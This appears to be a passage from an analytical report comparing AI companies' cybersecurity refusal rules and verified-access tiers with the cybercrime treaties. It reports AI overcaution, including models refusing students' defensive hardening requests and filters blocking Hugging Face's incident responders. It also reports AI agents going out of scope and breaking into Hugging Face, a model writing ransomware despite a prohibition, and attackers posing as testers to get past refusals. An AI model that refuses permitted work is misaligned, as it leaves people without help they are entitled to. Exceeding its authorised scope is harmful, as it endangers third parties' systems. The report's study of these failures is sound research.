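A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post by O'Keefe, argued that if a law is obviously good, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. In the same discussion, O'Keefe explained that the proposal covers only a defined set of laws, and thought the laws worth following were probably numerous and important enough to justify the effort. The commenter is right that law adds little where everyone agrees, but an outside rule would be most useful where people disagree, as they do about who should get the mail-server exploit.

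A more practical worry is that AI could enforce the law too perfectly. O'Keefe and colleagues report that workshop participants discussed how people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Computer-crime law depends heavily on restraint in enforcement. US federal prosecutors are told not to charge good-faith researchers, but an agent that strictly followed the statute might refuse to help with the same research. The original article accepts that agents should probably be able to take some legal risks, but does not settle how much.

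Developers would also have to decide which country's law to apply. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the countries where the developer, the servers, the user and the people affected are. A single exploit could involve four countries with different tool offences. Somebody would then have to interpret the chosen law, and a word like "primarily" is open to dispute.

The workshop report also warns that a model might learn to refuse some groups more often than others. In its example, a model learns that men commit more violent crime and refuses a man's request that it would have granted to a woman. With hacking tools, a model might be more suspicious of users who write in a particular language, which would be unfair to the testers among them.

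Some workshop participants thought that making companies liable for their AI agents might be enough to control private uses. Others doubted it, because insurers would pay many of the claims and cyber insurance doesn't seem to have improved security much. O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about requiring governments' AI agents to follow the law, since officials and states are often immune from lawsuits. They are unsure what the law should require of private developers. Their case for a legal requirement is therefore weakest for a commercial chatbot that writes an exploit for a customer, although its developer can still choose to make it follow the law.

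## Where do AI companies draw the line now?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, refuse most ordinary users who ask for a working exploit. Both have verified access schemes that let penetration testers get an exploit if they prove their identity and line of work. The treaties also allow for authorised testing, but the companies ask for proof in advance and refuse many requests that would not be crimes.

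### Anthropic's four classes

Anthropic published the rules for its filters, which it calls classifiers, when it re-released a model called Claude Fable 5. It trains the classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, disk-wiping programs, flooding a service, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
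| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, guessing or stealing passwords, moving from one hacked machine to the next | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure programming, installing fixes, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it, teaching | Allow |

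The mail-server exploit falls into the high-risk class, along with most of what penetration testers do. Anthropic accepts that this is normal professional work. It thinks a legitimate request differs from a harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which is close to how the treaties separate testers from criminals. Fable 5's classifiers can't check a user's identity or authorization, so they block legitimate requests along with harmful ones.

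Anthropic puts an activity in the prohibited class if it has "relatively little direct defensive benefit", is overtly criminal or contributes to very serious harm. The first ground resembles the treaties' primary-design test, but it depends on how much attackers and defenders each gain from a technique, not on why someone wrote a particular program. The class also includes techniques that defenders regularly use. For example, a tester may need to evade a hospital's antivirus software to show that a thief could. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of use but still prohibits the techniques because they could do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

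Anthropic can reasonably use a broader test than Germany's constitutional court, which refused to judge programs by whether they were suitable for crime. The court was protecting people from prison, and a company does not punish anyone by declining a request.

Anthropic's rule for finding flaws depends on what other companies' models can do. It wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can also find, because defenders need to fix them. It tries to block searches for complex flaws that usually only top experts could identify. The same request could move from the high-risk class to the low-risk one when a competitor releases a better model. The treaties make no such allowance for exploits that thieves could easily get elsewhere.

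Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some low-risk requests that it would prefer to allow, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin also includes some benign requests.

These rules don't cover fraud and scams without malware, as the underlying offences don't cover fraud. Other Anthropic filters may still block them. Anthropic warns that the four lists may change, and it has since released newer versions of Fable.

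### Who can get more from Claude

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals apply for fewer refusals. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, it changed from a single level of access to three tiers on 6 October 2026. The tiers cover recent models in the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet lines but not Fable.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
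|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
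| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of professional standing and staff background checks | Also permission to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |

An individual needs a paid account and a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must show one of several credentials, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for a flaw on the public CVE list. A smaller firm without any of these can submit several documents instead, including a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. An organisation's own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

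Most of this evidence is about the tester. A firm with the right accreditation doesn't have to send Anthropic each hospital's signed permission, although the tier covers only authorised tests. Under the treaties, however, only the owner's agreement matters, whether or not the tester is accredited.

Testing for clients also needs a second approval. By default, the programme covers work on an organisation's own code and systems, plus independent work such as bug bounties, in which companies reward people who report flaws. A firm hired to test a hospital's systems, for example, must apply separately to offer what Anthropic calls a managed service. The firm's staff may then use Claude on the hospital's behalf, but the hospital may not prompt the model or see its raw output. A tester with a client's contract is the clearest case for the treaty exemption, but must pass more checks than a company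 testing its own servers.

Some activities remain prohibited in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working
- physical damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent.

This list is shorter than the prohibited class for Fable 5 and leaves out malware and hiding from security software, though Anthropic doesn't present it as complete. A verified red team could hardly imitate real attackers without some of those techniques, so verification probably gives access to part of what Anthropic blocks for the public.

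The ban on denial of service goes beyond the treaties, which allow denial-of-service tests if the owner agrees. Some website owners pay testers to flood their sites with traffic to see how much the sites can handle.

Anthropic can turn down an organisation for reasons unrelated to any particular test. According to an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that it could be forced to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Under the treaties, by contrast, police who hack a suspect's phone with proper legal authority do not act without right. Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for Specialized Access.

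The same page lists malware analysis among the tasks that the filters may interrupt for unverified users, even though the Fable 5 rules classify taking malware apart as benign. An unverified analyst therefore cannot use the published classes to predict what every Claude model will do.

### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI introduced a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and then added special models that refuse less. The first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, came in April, and OpenAI had trained it further for defensive tasks such as analysing programs without their source code, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

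OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how much the response to a request depends on the user's level of access. In one example, similar to the mail-server request, the user names a published flaw in React, software for building websites, and asks for a working exploit. On an ordinary account, either a filter stops the exchange and shows an invitation to apply for verification, or the model refuses and offers to write a program that checks for unsafe versions. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

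When the user then asks for an attack on a live website, the model refuses, even with Trusted Access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model that OpenAI was then previewing for specialised work, prepares the attack and tries it on a test server. The lower level of access lets the user make the exploit, and only the higher one lets them use it on somebody's system, which is roughly where the treaties separate the tool offence from illegal access. A verified user at the lower level still couldn't get help with stealing passwords, spreading malware or attacking third parties' systems.

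In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, while Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and advanced research. The company also released GPT-5.6-Cyber for the Red tier. It tested how often each model answered requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator access.

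| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Daybreak Blue removed the separate filters that screen requests to Sol, but Sol still refused nearly everything in the test because of its training. OpenAI had to train a different model to help professionals with this work. The figures measure only willingness to answer, not whether the people asking had permission.

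One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a tool that gets around a computer's password protection and decrypts a browser's cookies, the small files that can keep a person logged in to websites. Of the four setups OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A prosecutor who saw only the tool's features might well conclude that it was designed for crime, but OpenAI supplies it because the company has vetted the user.

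OpenAI's current rules depend on the model as well as the user. According to the company's help page, the Blue tier reduces refusals on several older or smaller models, but users of GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable general-purpose model, need the Red tier. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but it now accepts Red applications only from businesses, although some individuals may have access as an exception.

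Individuals who apply for Blue must be at least 18, prove their identity and have a paid plan. They also need a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login, according to a slightly older version of OpenAI's page. Organisations go through a business identity check, then a suitability review. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Treaties don't require a tester to be useful to anyone else, so OpenAI could still turn down an honest beginner who poses no legal problem.

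Approved users must accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy. It bans compromising a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, including through dual-use activities "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". A dual-use activity needs to meet only one of those three conditions to break the policy, whereas the tool offence requires both criminal intent and a lack of right.

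Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes security work for clients harder than internal work. Its help page allows users to test other people's systems with the owners' explicit authorisation. But OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* allows Daybreak to be used only for internal work and excludes "externally offered security services". On a strict reading, a firm hired by a hospital to break into its systems cannot use ordinary Daybreak access for the job, even with the hospital's signed permission. OpenAI refers such firms to a separate partner programme.

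### GPT-6 Cyber and the limits of a test

OpenAI released a more capable version on 5 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained this model to find and confirm exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". Scope means the machines and methods that a test covers.

The company had a recent reason to worry about this. In July, AI agents working on a task in its test environments broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They resembled the agent that moves from ten authorised hospital machines to an eleventh that is not authorised.

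*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes ExploitGym Honeypot, a test that OpenAI built for the launch. A honeypot is a decoy that invites attack. The model receives a difficult assignment in an environment where OpenAI has made other services easy to break into. Attacking any of these services counts as going out of scope, even if it would help with the assignment.

| Model | Safety instructions | Runs that went out of scope |
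|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | None | 5.51% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | None | 0.07% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Included | None observed |

Without instructions, the older model went out of bounds in about one run in 18, and the new one in about one in 1,400. That is a large improvement in the behaviour the test measures, but it doesn't prove that the model will respect every boundary in a real network. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model that GPT-6 Cyber is based on, warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also asks readers to consider evidence that the model can recognise when it is being evaluated.

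The test assumes that the assignment is legitimate. If a thief enters the hospital's server as the authorised target, a model that stays perfectly within scope will still attack it. OpenAI relies on its access checks to keep such users out. Riley reports that only some approved Daybreak Red customers can use GPT-6 Cyber at first, and that by default their API requests must come from approved networks.

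### Google and the open-weight developers

Google also gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model when it launched in September 2026, according to Riley. The December 2024 version of Google's general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI banned content that facilitates malware or disrupts other people's systems. It allowed exceptions for purposes such as education and science, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. These exceptions are broader than the treaties' exemption for testing in that they don't require the system owner's permission, but Google decides when they apply.

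A developer that publishes an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, has fewer options. It can train the model to refuse and write conditions into the licence, but it can't filter requests or check users' identities when the model runs on someone else's computer. Meta's 2024 use policy for Llama 3, for example, banned creating malware or doing anything else that could impair a computer system. A criminal who ignores that ban breaks the licence, but Meta would normally not find out.

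### Company rules beside the treaties

The table compares the main elements of the tool offence with the rules of the two companies that have described theirs in most detail.

| Element | Treaties | Anthropic | OpenAI | Compared with the treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of help | Programs, other devices and access data | Requests of any kind, though teaching and general descriptions are allowed | Instructions as well as code | Stricter |
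| Primary design | The program must be designed or adapted primarily for an underlying offence | Blocks techniques with little defensive benefit, and exploits for unverified users | Blocks exploits for unverified users | Stricter |
| Authorised testing | Exempt if the owner agrees | Identity and professional checks, separate approval for client work | Identity or business checks, training to stay in scope | Stricter about proof, looser about each test |
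| Direct intent | The person must want the tool used for crime | Blocks stated malicious intent in every tier | Bans malicious intent or missing authorisation | Stricter, because a lack of permission is enough |
| Related crimes | Four underlying offences | Adds harms such as election interference | Any compromise of a system | Anthropic is wider, OpenAI similar |

Both companies decide what to refuse mostly by how dangerous the request is and whether they have approved the account. Signs of the user's intent play a smaller part. A rule against stated malicious intent catches only users who admit it. OpenAI goes somewhat further with GPT-6 Astra, which it has trained to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

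The treaties exempt hobbyists who write exploits at home, but AI companies can be stricter. Anthropic allows exploit writing only for organisations, so individuals can't get this help even if they prove their identity and honestly explain why they want it. OpenAI is less strict and might give an individual with Daybreak Blue a simple exploit for a published flaw.

OpenAI forbids using Daybreak on systems that the user neither owns nor has explicit authorisation to test. This would prevent the researcher who surveys hospitals' servers without permission from using it for the survey, even in Belgium, where the law may protect the survey.

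Company rules are looser once a user has been approved for the scheme. Suppose one of the 75 approved users at a testing firm decides to rob a hospital and asks for the mail-server exploit without mentioning the plan. The model will probably help, because the firm's credentials are genuine and the request looks like the account's other requests. Under the treaties, the employee's criminal intent matters as much as anyone else's, and an employer's accreditation is no defence. Both companies monitor approved users and can withdraw access, but the employee may already have the exploit before they do.

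Anthropic doesn't cite either treaty in its four classes, and neither company does in its pages on verified access. The closest resemblance is in OpenAI's abuse policy, which uses the terms confidentiality, integrity and availability. The same three terms appear in the Budapest Convention's heading for its first five offences, including the one on tools, but they are standard in computer security, so OpenAI probably didn't take them from the treaty. To justify letting Fable 5 look for flaws, Anthropic instead quotes the US government's view that responsibly disclosing new flaws is nearly always in the national interest.

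## Can an AI tell an authorised tester from an attacker, and what do its mistakes cost?

In cases like the mail-server request, an AI can't reliably tell a tester from an attacker by what they write, so it will refuse some testers and help some attackers. Researchers have measured how often AIs refuse honest people better than how often they help attackers, because they can collect requests from people they know to be honest but can rarely get attackers to take part in studies.

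### Refusals in a student competition

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students sent to AI models during the contest. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. The students had permission to defend these systems, so the study counts every refusal as a mistake.

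The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The refusal rate was highest, at 43.8%, for system hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to keep intruders out. It was 34.3% for analysing malware, 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% for responding to an intrusion. The models refused no requests to help read logs. Hardening is among the most defensive kinds of security work, so its refusal rate is difficult to justify on any view of what an AI should refuse.

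The wording of a request made a large difference.

| What the request contained | Refused when present | Refused when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack words, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A sign of authorisation, such as "blue team" (the defending side) | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| A sign of authorisation, counting only requests with attack words | 50.0% | 28.7% |

Students who indicated that they had permission were refused almost twice as often as those who didn't. One possible explanation is that people mention permission mainly when their request looks suspicious. To test this, the researchers had requests rewritten without the signs of authorisation. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the signs themselves led to some of the refusals.

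In one example, a student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Llama refused when the student said it was for a "competition try-out" but complied when the rewritten request called it a "challenge". The change is small, and a challenge sounds about as authorised as a competition. The researchers describe rewriting requests that the models had already refused. Models' responses vary from one attempt to the next, so part of the fall in refusals may be chance.

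Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why mentioning permission might backfire. The mention may signal to the model that the request is sensitive. Models may also have learned to treat such claims as a trick, because attackers often pretend to be security researchers.

The researchers trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only whether a request contained attack words or signs of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models were probably responding to how closely a request resembled harmful ones rather than to particular words, which is a problem for defenders, who have to discuss attacks to stop them.

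### How reliable are the figures?

The study labelled requests by searching for keywords, which can mislead. "Defender" counted as a sign of authorisation, so a question about the antivirus program Microsoft Defender would qualify. "Dump" counted as an attack word, although database administrators use it for an ordinary backup.

Campbell and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for phrases. One phrase was "could be misused for", so an answer that gave full instructions with that warning counted as a refusal. When three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand, they judged 35% to be refusals. The phrase search had flagged 50%, and the two methods disagreed on 20% of the responses. These figures imply that about 35 of the 100 flagged responses weren't refusals, and that the search missed about five that were. The researchers therefore describe their refusal rates as upper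 bounds.

The published percentages imply that fewer than 150 of the 2,390 requests contained a sign of authorisation, and that only about ten of those also contained an attack word. The 50% refusal rate for that last group is therefore based on about five refusals.

A bigger limitation is that the sample contained no attackers, so the study measures how often models refused defenders but can't show how well they distinguished defenders from attackers. A useful filter that refused 12% of students and 90% of attackers would get the same result in this study as a useless one that refused 12% of both.

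### What newer models do

A more recent study, *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), found far fewer outright refusals. It tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 150 real questions from Security StackExchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. Three experts had classed 50 of the questions as benign, 50 as ambiguous and 50 as high-risk.

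The models answered nearly every benign question in full. The 50 ambiguous questions, each put to eight models, produced 400 results:

- 301 full answers
- 76 partial answers, which held back the most usable details
- 9 refusals by the model
- 14 blocks by the provider's filters.

The models were clearly less likely to help with dangerous requests, but on a sample of 25 high-risk questions they still gave full answers 102 times out of 200.

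These results aren't directly comparable with the student study's, because the questions and scoring were different. The newest models, such as Claude Fable 5, also have stricter filters than most of the models tested. But the results suggest that refusing plainly defensive questions is no longer a general problem.

The experts sorted the questions by what people asked for, since they couldn't know who was asking. One person said they were testing their own website, which limited how often anyone could try to log in, and asked how to make repeated password guesses appear to come from several computers. The experts classed this as high-risk and thought a model should refuse, because saying that a website is yours doesn't prove it. If the person did own the website, the refusal the experts recommended would be an over-refusal.

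Yang and colleagues also found that earlier messages affected the result. When they gave the model an invented conversation in which it had already refused the same request twice, its rate of full answers to the ambiguous questions fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. When it had agreed twice in the invented conversation, the rate rose to 81.0%, although a smaller repeat of the experiment didn't reproduce that increase. A tester who gets one unlucky refusal may therefore get less help for the rest of the conversation, unless they know to start a new one.

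Breaking a task into steps also made the models less helpful. Full answers fell from 74.2% to 57.2% when the request came after an explanation, a discussion of feasibility and a limited demonstration. This may help against attackers who split up a task to hide its purpose, but full answers to benign questions also fell, from 199 out of 200 to 180.

AI agents can look for more evidence than chatbots can, because they can inspect the computer they are about to attack, but they often don't. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' refusals depended more on how a request described its target than on what the target really was. Even an agent that checks carefully may learn who owns a server but be unable to confirm that the owner has authorised a test.

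In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the operators passed their work off as legitimate security testing. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the case as a failure of refusal policies that caused real harm.

### Why most refusals can hit testers

If attackers are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter refuses will come from honest people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company receives 10,000 requests for exploits, 100 from attackers and 9,900 from testers. Its filter refuses 90% of the attackers' requests and 5% of the testers'. That is 90 requests from attackers and 495 from testers, so about 85% of the 585 refusals are mistakes.

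The share of refusals that are mistakes depends heavily on how common attackers are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests came from attackers, the same filter would refuse 900 attackers and 450 testers, so only a third of its refusals would be mistakes. The real proportion of attackers is hard to know because a company would have to tell them apart from testers to count them accurately, just as it must to block them accurately.

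Extra information about a user helps to tell authorised testers from attackers only if it is more common in one group than in the other. The table shows how this works for the original 10,000 requests.

| What the company knows | Attackers | Testers | Testers per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the request | 100 | 9,900 | 99 |
| The user claims permission, as 60% of both groups do | 60 | 5,940 | 99 |
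| The user claims permission, as 80% of attackers and 40% of testers do | 80 | 3,960 | About 50 |
| The user has a credential, as 1% of attackers and 50% of testers do | 1 | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| The user has no credential | 99 | 4,950 | 50 |

If both groups claim permission equally often, the claim doesn't help tell them apart. If attackers claim it more often, because they need a cover story, the claim is evidence against the user. In that case, the models in the student study were right to treat the claim as grounds for more suspicion, even though this left the students worse off.

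A credential is much better evidence. In the example, a tester is 50 times as likely as an attacker to have one, so it raises the odds that a user is honest from 99 to 1 to 4,950 to 1. This is the argument for verified access. If the company exempts users with credentials from its filter and leaves it unchanged for everyone else, it wrongly refuses about 248 testers instead of 495 and helps at most one more attacker.

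The other half of the testers, who have no credential, are slightly worse off. Their group now has 50 honest users per attacker instead of 99, so the company has more reason to tighten the filter for it. The group would include students, hobbyists and testers at small firms.

The benefit also depends on keeping credentials away from attackers. In October 2026, attackers broke into an older system at OpenCode, which makes an AI programming agent. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), some users of its online Console had stored the keys to their AI accounts there, and developers reported charges they hadn't authorised. A thief using a verified tester's key looks like that tester unless the AI company checks something else, such as the network the request comes from.

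AI companies publish few figures that could be used in this calculation. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this includes justified blocks, so it is not the rate of mistakes. It is also a share of all sessions, most of which presumably have nothing to do with security. If security professionals accounted for 2% of sessions, Anthropic could block all of those sessions and still report a figure below 5%.

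In June Anthropic called Fable 5's safeguards "stricter than would be ideal", CyberScoop reported. It then gave Fable 5.1 an even wider safety margin because that model was better at hacking. But it also relaxed one rule, so any user can now ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code.

### What refusals cost defenders

The clearest case of harm comes from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. Its staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained large numbers of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), these filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

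The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. They finished the analysis in hours, though such work would usually take days. Hugging Face didn't estimate how long the refusals had delayed the work. It saw another advantage in the switch, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its own systems. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready that they can run themselves, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures".

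This was a serious failure, because the staff were trying to understand an attack that had already happened to their own company and didn't need a new exploit. A filter that reacts to attack commands will tend to block an investigator who pastes in thousands of them, even though the intruder already has them all.

Bianco (2026) drew stronger conclusions from the case in *The safety penalty*, an article for the security company Cisco Talos. Bianco argued that filters designed to protect the public are "a bug" for a company's security team. Every refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand, while attackers can avoid this delay by using open-weight models that rarely refuse. Bianco advised security teams to track how often their models refuse, and either keep a fallback model or choose one that doesn't refuse at all.

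Tracking refusals is sensible whatever one thinks of the filters. Bianco's claim that defenders bear the burden of restrictions "without getting a capability edge in return" is less convincing. If open-weight models had caught up, defenders could switch to them and lose little. Refusals hurt defenders because the commercial models are still better at some of the work.

Many companies also can't switch as quickly as Hugging Face, because they don't have the staff or computers to run a large model. Verified access should help them, but only if they apply before an attack, because approval can take days.

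### Testers who look elsewhere

Penetration testers have a similar complaint. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article that draws on TechCrunch reporting, describes models that answer inconsistently even after verification. The same request may get a detailed answer one day and a refusal another. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said testers need to try exploits because a suspected flaw may be impossible to reach in practice or may appear only in a rare configuration.

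Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thought American companies' rules were pushing law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open-weight models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported similar fears after the Hugging Face case. If testers move, American companies lose customers and the chance to monitor that work for signs of misuse.

Researchers also move to local models because an undisclosed flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and they don't want to send it to another company's servers. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, said colleagues there use commercial models mostly to work out how programs function, and do the more sensitive work on local models. They would probably still use local models for that work if the commercial ones never refused. Other researchers told TechCrunch that the filters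 hardly affected them, because they used AI only for preparation and found the flaws themselves.

Identity checks have drawbacks too. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, by the security specialist Helton (2026), describes asking Claude in April to find patterns in the settings of a common programming tool. A filter blocked this harmless request, and Helton received an invitation to apply for verification. Approval took a few days and came with a warning that some tasks, such as writing ransomware, would remain off limits. Helton found that Claude wrote ransomware anyway.

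Helton therefore met both kinds of error within weeks, first a refusal of harmless work and then help with something that Anthropic prohibits. Helton compared the scheme to the identity checks that banks must run on customers, and thought the verification "wasn't exactly robust". Anthropic has since replaced that scheme with the three-tier one. Better checks would keep out more attackers, but they would also take longer and exclude more honest people who lack the right documents.

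### What the refusals are protecting against

The harm a successful attacker could do has grown quickly in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests how well models can attack simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier 32-step test network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

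By December the AI Security Institute had built a harder network, called Zero Energy. Experts had reviewed the network's security design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

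The test was easier than a real attack because no security staff were watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also switched off the model's safeguards, so the public version would not behave this way. But that makes the test especially relevant here, because it measures what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Almost any thief could afford an attack that costs $50. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

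The filter in the earlier example refuses 495 testers to stop 90 attackers, or 5.5 testers for each attacker. If a refusal delays a tester by an afternoon and a break-in costs a hospital millions, that is a good trade. But some of the 90 attackers will get the same exploit from another model. If nine in ten do, the filter prevents only nine attacks and refuses 55 testers for each one.

The further open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the fewer attackers can get help elsewhere. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The Institute cautioned that this result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match more recent jumps in ability, such as Mythos Preview's.

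If open-weight models continue to lag by the same amount, one will match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. Refusals can't keep such abilities from attackers permanently, but they can give defenders several months to find and fix flaws with the better models. This delay helps most against attacks that only the newest models can carry out. Refusing to write a simple exploit that an open-weight model can already write does little for defenders, but hinders the tester just as much.

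In October 2026, security researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. An attacker could have used them to take over a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the flaws had gone unnoticed for years and that OpenAI said AI had found them before attackers did. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) calls the finding one of AI's most consequential security discoveries so far. A model that refused to look for flaws would have left these for someone else to find.

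The same case shows why a company might refuse requests for exploits once a flaw is public. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that AI had helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the repairs, but might also make servers without the update easier to target. Website operators around the world took their services offline as a precaution while they prepared to install the update.

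In the days after such an announcement, administrators and attackers have the same reasons to ask for an exploit as in the mail-server case, and attackers may make up a much larger share of the requests than usual. If so, more of a filter's refusals would be correct. But most administrators only need to find which of their servers lack the update and install it, and a model can help with that without writing an exploit.

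## Is there enough agreement behind the treaties to justify a refusal?

Governments agree widely enough on the tool offence to support refusing the thief in the mail-server case, though a company hardly needs a treaty to justify that refusal. They agree much less about researchers who work without permission, and neither treaty limits what a government's own hackers may do under its own law.

### The case for relying on the treaties

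The United States has been a party to the Budapest Convention for almost twenty years. China and Russia, which never joined it, have signed the UN Convention. The two texts, written 23 years apart, define the tool offence in nearly the same words. These governments disagree about censorship, surveillance and who should run the internet, so an offence that appears in treaties signed by all three probably doesn't serve any one country's politics.

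The UN negotiations were also so bitter that any agreement is notable. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) describes more than two years of division over the treaty's approach, content and wording. No AI company's policy has been through negotiation like this. Anthropic and OpenAI write their own rules on hacking and can change them whenever they like.

The second agreement is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems, though. Delegates copied the article on tools from the Budapest Convention instead of drafting a new one, and many of them represented countries that already belonged to that convention. They may have approved of the wording, or they may have accepted it so they could concentrate on the arguments about surveillance and human rights.

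### Treaty crimes and norms that bind every state

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but a few rules of international law, called peremptory norms, bind every state. They include the bans on genocide, torture and slavery. A state cannot avoid one by staying out of a treaty or making a reservation, and any treaty that conflicts with one is void.

Customary law falls between the two. It develops from what most states do because they believe the law requires it, and it binds even states that have signed no treaty, except those that objected persistently while the rule was forming. The tool offence could become custom, but both treaties let states opt out of most of it, which makes it hard to argue that states already feel bound by it.

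A model that refuses to help plan a genocide is applying a norm that no government may reject, whereas the treaties behind a refusal to write an exploit bind only the governments that chose to join. A user elsewhere could object that their country never agreed to them. Few people would accept that excuse from someone stealing patient records, because the theft is wrong whatever the thief's government has signed. This is a moral judgement that doesn't depend on the treaty, although the treaty supports it.

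### Which states have opted out

Twelve of the 82 parties to the Council of Europe convention have limited the tool offence through reservations. The last column is the most relevant to an AI that writes programs.

| State | What it excluded | Must it still punish making and supplying an exploit for a thief? |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, Switzerland | Everything except supplying passwords and other access data | No |
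| Sri Lanka | Everything about programs, and all possession | No |
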